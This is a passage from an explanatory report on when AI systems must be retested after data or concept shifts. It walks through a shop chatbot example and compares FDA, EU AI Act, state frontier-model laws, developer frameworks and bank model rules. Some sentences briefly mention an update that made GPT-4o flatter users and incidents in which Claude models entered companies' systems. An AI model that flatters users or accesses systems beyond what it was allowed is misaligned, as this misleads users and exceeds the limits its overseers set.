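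Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of actions, gives the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and plans a path through it. The 300 cases should therefore test what the system does as well as what it predicts.

### A worked procedure

Suppose an online shop's chatbot serves customers in eight languages and decides on 2,000 refund requests a day. On 1 March, a court ruling changes who is entitled to a refund, which is a concept shift.

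That day, the shop stops the chatbot from issuing refunds. The chatbot still drafts decisions, but employees make the final ones. This limits the harm. It also produces fresh labels, as long as the employees who label the test cases decide before they see the draft. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and an employee who approved the drafts without checking them would copy the chatbot's mistakes into the labels.

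By 3 March, the developers have adapted the chatbot to the ruling. They freeze this version, so that any further change counts as a new version and needs its own tests. They correct the refund labels in the old tests, then run those tests on both the old and new versions. They read every request whose outcome changed. They expect changes in refund decisions, so they look most closely at other changes, such as the chatbot revealing a customer's address when it previously would not.

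From 4 to 27 March, employees label 100 refund requests a day, spread evenly over the eight languages, until they have 300 in each. A failure is any refund that the chatbot wrongly grants or refuses. Suppose seven languages have no failures and Polish has two. The upper limit on the Polish failure rate is then about 2.1%, so employees continue to decide Polish refunds. If the developers use those two failures to improve the chatbot, the Polish requests are no longer a fresh test, and the developers need 300 new ones. They must also retest the other languages, unless they can limit the change to Polish.

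On 28 March, the shop starts a staged release by letting the chatbot decide 5% of refund requests in the seven languages, which is at most 100 a day. Even at a failure rate of 1%, the chatbot would make about one wrong decision a day, compared with up to 20 after a full release. Employees check these decisions, and the shop raises the share to 25% and later 100% if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends naming in advance the person who can stop the release. It also warns against checking an ordinary 95% interval every day, because with enough checks, one will look good or bad by chance. A staged release can also expose faults that no test covered, such as a payment tool that fails under heavy use.

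The shop keeps the previous version, but that version still applies the old refund rule. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because only the model had changed. After a concept shift, the safe way to roll back is to return the decisions to employees. Rolling back doesn't recover money the chatbot has already paid out or help a customer who accepted a wrong refusal. The shop therefore also records which version made each decision and lets employees reopen the affected cases.

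## Rules on when a changed model must be tested again

The online shop in that example decides for itself when to test, but laws or official guidance cover some of these decisions for medical device makers, large AI developers and banks. The trigger, or the condition that requires a new test, can be a change in the model, its use or the world, the passing of time, or an incident. A sudden distribution shift is a change in the world, but most of the rules in December 2026 depend on changes to the model.

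### Medical devices: agreeing on the tests in advance

In the United States, manufacturers need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical devices, including some AI software. They generally need new authorization before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or a major change in its intended use. A company that retrains its software every few months would spend much of its time waiting for the FDA's decisions.

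Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers have planned changes reviewed in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores a new version must reach. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together. If the manufacturer follows the plan and the new version passes, it can release the update without asking the FDA again.

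One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that the manufacturer wants to retrain to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this only if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but if the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin three points, the manufacturer would have to show that the retrained alarm's sensitivity is above 87%. An alarm that caught 89.5% of 1,000 emergencies would pass, because the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 87.9%, but with the same rate on 200 emergencies the bound would be about 85.9% and the alarm would fail. After a sudden shift, the manufacturer would have the plan ready but might still wait months for enough new cases.

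Plans work best for changes that somebody foresaw. In another FDA example, the maker of software for examining skin lesions can add new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but it needs a new authorization to use heat-sensing cameras. In a third, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answers), so it also needs a new authorization. This problem would be common after a concept shift. For example, if doctors redefined a disease, a plan that specified the old definition would be of little use.

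The FDA mentions observed drift as one possible reason to retrain, along with a fixed schedule or a certain amount of new data. But a manufacturer that decides against a planned change hasn't broken its plan, so a drift trigger lets the company update the device but doesn't require it to retrain.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025 under the same title. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is, and selling a device after departing from an approved plan can be illegal.

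### The FDA's emergency policies of 2020

In 2020, the FDA let manufacturers make some changes to medical devices without the usual new clearance. For imaging systems, it did "not intend to object" to limited changes in image-analysis software for urgent COVID-19 needs, as long as they didn't create an "undue risk", according to the policy quoted by AAPM, an association of medical physicists. Manatt's *Navigating FDA's Wave of Enforcement Discretion Policies* describes a similar policy for remote monitoring, which covered moving a device from hospitals to homes and using it with COVID-19 patients. A third policy, in May, relaxed the rules for devices that need the FDA's stricter premarket approval. Mezher (2020), in *FDA issues guidance on PMA, HDE supplements amid COVID-19*, reported that it was meant to help companies deal with shortages and closed factories.

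| | Change control plan | 2020 imaging policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA reviews before the change | The planned change, the tests and the pass marks | Nothing, for changes within the policy |
| Who checks the new version | The manufacturer, using the approved tests | The manufacturer, using its own judgment of undue risk |
| Which changes it covers | Those in the plan | Limited changes for urgent COVID-19 needs |
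| How long it lasts | As long as the plan remains valid | Until the declared emergency ended, in May 2023 |

Under the emergency policies, the FDA still recommended how companies should validate and label some of the devices they modified, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But a hospital could not assume that the FDA had seen any results for a modified product. Accepting less evidence in return for speed was reasonable in spring 2020, when many hospitals had no better tool. The policies would have been easier to defend if the FDA had also set a deadline for companies to publish test results.

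Neither approach required a company to test unchanged software when the patient population changed. Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained, not because a regulation required it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, including those for data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products.

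Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after a system's release that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count. This exemption resembles an FDA change plan, but the FDA has to approve its plans, while most providers of stand-alone systems in Europe will assess their own.

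An epidemic or a new slang word isn't a change to the system, so it can't be a substantial modification. The Act deals with such events through Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that it still complies. This monitoring could reveal a sudden shift, but Article 72 sets no deadline for a new accuracy test after one. Providers also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and investigate them. Certificates issued by outside bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

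These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Systems already on the market before those dates get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns. Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring model in 2027, and a recession in 2029 makes it inaccurate. The model stays outside the high-risk rules if the company leaves it alone, but a major redesign to fix it would bring it under them. Ordinary retraining may not count as a significant design change, but a cautious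 lawyer might still advise against it.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and they have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role.

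Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's severe risks are acceptable. They must update it when they have good reason to think this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. Another example is a development that undermines the external validity of earlier tests, meaning that their results no longer extend to current conditions. This is the clearest reference to a change in the world in any of these rules.

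A developer that changes a model on purpose must update its report on the model before releasing the new version. If the report needs updating for another reason, the developer must do so within a reasonable time. Developers must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed. An unchanged model therefore gets an updated report only if the developer recognizes that something else has changed.

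The code covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It usually would not cover a chatbot that gives outdated election dates or denies real news, even if the chatbot misleads many people.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the safety duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's count includes the computing used for later modifications, so an update can push a model over the threshold.

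Under the Californian law, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main trigger is the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must publish a report before or at release. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses the same words.

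| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By release | By release |
| Review of the developer's safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
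| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) dates California's signing to 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The penalty figures are from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which also reports that New York lowered its maximum penalty from the original $30 million.

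Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and then comply with that framework. A developer that defines the term narrowly could release many updates without a new report, but it would have to publish its approach, so outsiders could at least criticize it.

Both laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users probably posed no such risk. Even the incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems were probably not critical safety incidents under SB 53, since they caused no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

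### The developers' own frameworks

SB 53 makes large developers' published frameworks enforceable, so their rules on when to retest a model matter more than those in an ordinary company policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

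The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release, and another for later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a new assessment after a large increase in training or six months of accumulated improvements. Since its revision in February 2026, the policy has relied more on risk reports due every three to six months.

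The companies run most of these tests themselves, sometimes with outside evaluators. OpenAI's trigger for changes in use and Anthropic's regular reports could both lead to a new assessment of a model whose weights haven't changed. But these triggers are meant to detect new dangerous abilities, so they may not apply to a model that has merely become less reliable because the world has changed.

Both state laws also let developers rewrite the triggers if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FDA, by contrast, must authorize a change to an approved plan before the manufacturer can use it.

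### Bank models in the United States and the United Kingdom

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the earlier guidance had been in place for 15 years. It recommended reviewing every model at least once a year, while the new guidance leaves the timing to each bank.

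The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that people independent enough to challenge a model's developers validate the model, usually before its first use. Banks should then monitor whether it still performs as expected, given possible changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". A lockdown would change several of these at once. If performance gets worse, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

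The guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells the people who rely on the model about its limitations and adds controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

This guidance is advisory, so the regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators involved, says a request for information on banks' use of AI, including those systems, will follow.

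The UK's expectations are firmer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published statement SS1/23 in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks should monitor models against set thresholds, consider whether changes in customers or markets call for an adjustment, and have independent staff revalidate each model periodically, with more frequent and thorough checks for important models. The statement sets no single interval for revalidation. It isn't law, but supervisors can hold a bank to it.

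### Which changes count

| Rule | Change in the model | Change in use | Change in the world | Passing of time | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | New authorization, or tests under an approved plan | New authorization | No specific test | No fixed retest | Report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | New assessment if substantial | New assessment | Monitoring | Some certificates expire | Report and investigation |
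| EU code of practice | Updated report if material | Updated report if material | Updated report if earlier tests lose validity | Six months, if the model has changed | Updated report if serious |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Report if substantial | None specified | None specified | Yearly review of the framework | Report |
| US bank guidance | Validation advised | Extra analysis advised | Monitoring advised | No fixed interval | None specified |
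| UK bank statement | Validation expected | Review expected | Monitoring expected | Periodic revalidation | None specified |

A developer can comply with the incident rules by describing what happened, and with the yearly review by rereading its framework, without testing the model again.

### An overnight change with an unchanged model

Suppose a government orders a strict lockdown on a Monday night because of a new respiratory illness. By Tuesday, three models are receiving different data than before, although nobody has changed the models. They are an FDA-authorized hospital alarm, a large bank's model for predicting which customers will repay their loans, and a frontier developer's chatbot, which people now ask about symptoms.

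The hospital alarm needs no new FDA authorization, because the device and its intended use are the same. Its manufacturer still has to handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these duties begin after something has gone wrong. If the manufacturer has a change plan with a drift trigger, it may leave the alarm as it is or retrain it, but it has to run the agreed tests after retraining.

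Under the guidance, an American bank should check its loan model but can't be criticized just for failing to. A UK bank covered by SS1/23 would have a harder time explaining to its supervisor why it hadn't checked the model. If the bank also uses the model in the EU, the AI Act requires nothing in December 2026. After December 2027, the provider of a newly released credit-scoring model would have to monitor it, but the lockdown alone wouldn't require a new conformity assessment. None of these checks could reveal the final default rate as early as Tuesday.

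The chatbot's developer doesn't have to write a new report under SB 53, and wouldn't have to under the RAISE Act once it takes effect. The EU code probably doesn't require one either, since new questions about coughs don't undermine a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. If somebody instead published a simple way to switch off the model's safeguards, the earlier tests of those safeguards would be much less useful, and the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time.

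On Tuesday morning, no rule here clearly requires any of the three models to be fully retested. If the companies start repairing them on Wednesday, several rules may apply.

### The case for event-based triggers

An event-based trigger would require an operator to retest a system after a specified change in the world, even if the system had not changed. A test score depends on where the test cases come from as well as on the model, so rules that require retesting only for a new model don't cover changes in that source.

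Triggers based on changes to the model can also discourage repairs. A company that retrains a failing system has to pay for tests and perhaps wait for approval, while a competitor that leaves an equally bad system in place pays nothing. An event-based trigger would require both companies to check how well their systems work.

NIST's July 2020 test of older face-recognition algorithms on masked faces showed that testing unchanged systems can be very informative. No rule required that test, and NIST could run it only because it had a standing testing program. A hospital or bank without such a program would need some other reason to start testing.

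### Cost, vagueness and delay

Cost is a serious objection to retesting after every detected change, because most changes in the data are harmless. A drift detector that checks a system weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off about 2.6 times a year when nothing has changed. If each alarm required 300 new labels for each of eight groups, the operator would pay for more than 6,000 labels a year without learning much.

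A rule could avoid most tests triggered by false alarms by requiring two weekly alarms in a row. If the weeks are independent, that would happen by chance only about once in eight years, but waiting for the second alarm would delay testing by a week. The first test could also be small. If a system's error rate had risen from 5% to 20%, a random sample of 100 cases would contain about 20 errors instead of five, a difference that is hard to miss. A sample of that size couldn't establish a 1% failure rate or show what had happened to each group, but it could show whether the larger test was urgent.

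Vagueness is harder to avoid. A pandemic is clearly an event, but lawyers could argue about whether a new insult or a rise in interest rates counts as one. "Substantially modified" is vague too, and the state laws deal with this by making developers explain how they apply the term. An event-based rule could go further and require measurable triggers in advance. For example, a hospital might have to review an alarm whenever the share of patients who set it off reached one and a half times its normal level. At the 24 hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, the share would have reached that level by the second week after the first COVID-19 case.

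Measurements of this kind would miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs and alerts unchanged. A written list of events that trigger retesting, such as a new diagnostic code or a court ruling, could cover some of these cases, because people usually know when such events take effect. Someone other than the developer should approve the list and the thresholds, as the FDA does with change plans. Otherwise, companies will have a reason to choose triggers that rarely go off.

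The third objection is that tests delay urgent fixes. If a hospital alarm is overwhelming nurses or a filter is missing threats, waiting 24 days for labels could do more harm than releasing an imperfect repair. But a duty to test can still allow operators to release urgent fixes first. The American bank guidance already allows urgent use with extra controls, and the FDA did much the same in 2020. A rule could let an operator release a fix immediately, limit what the system may do, and withdraw permission after, say, 60 days unless the operator has published a test.

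A deadline would still be hard to meet in some emergencies. Facebook lost its human reviewers when its software most needed checking, and hospitals in April 2020 had few doctors to spare for labeling old records. Regulators would need the power to extend the deadline, and operators could abuse extensions. Requiring the system to stay under human control or switched off during an extension would at least give operators a reason to finish the test.
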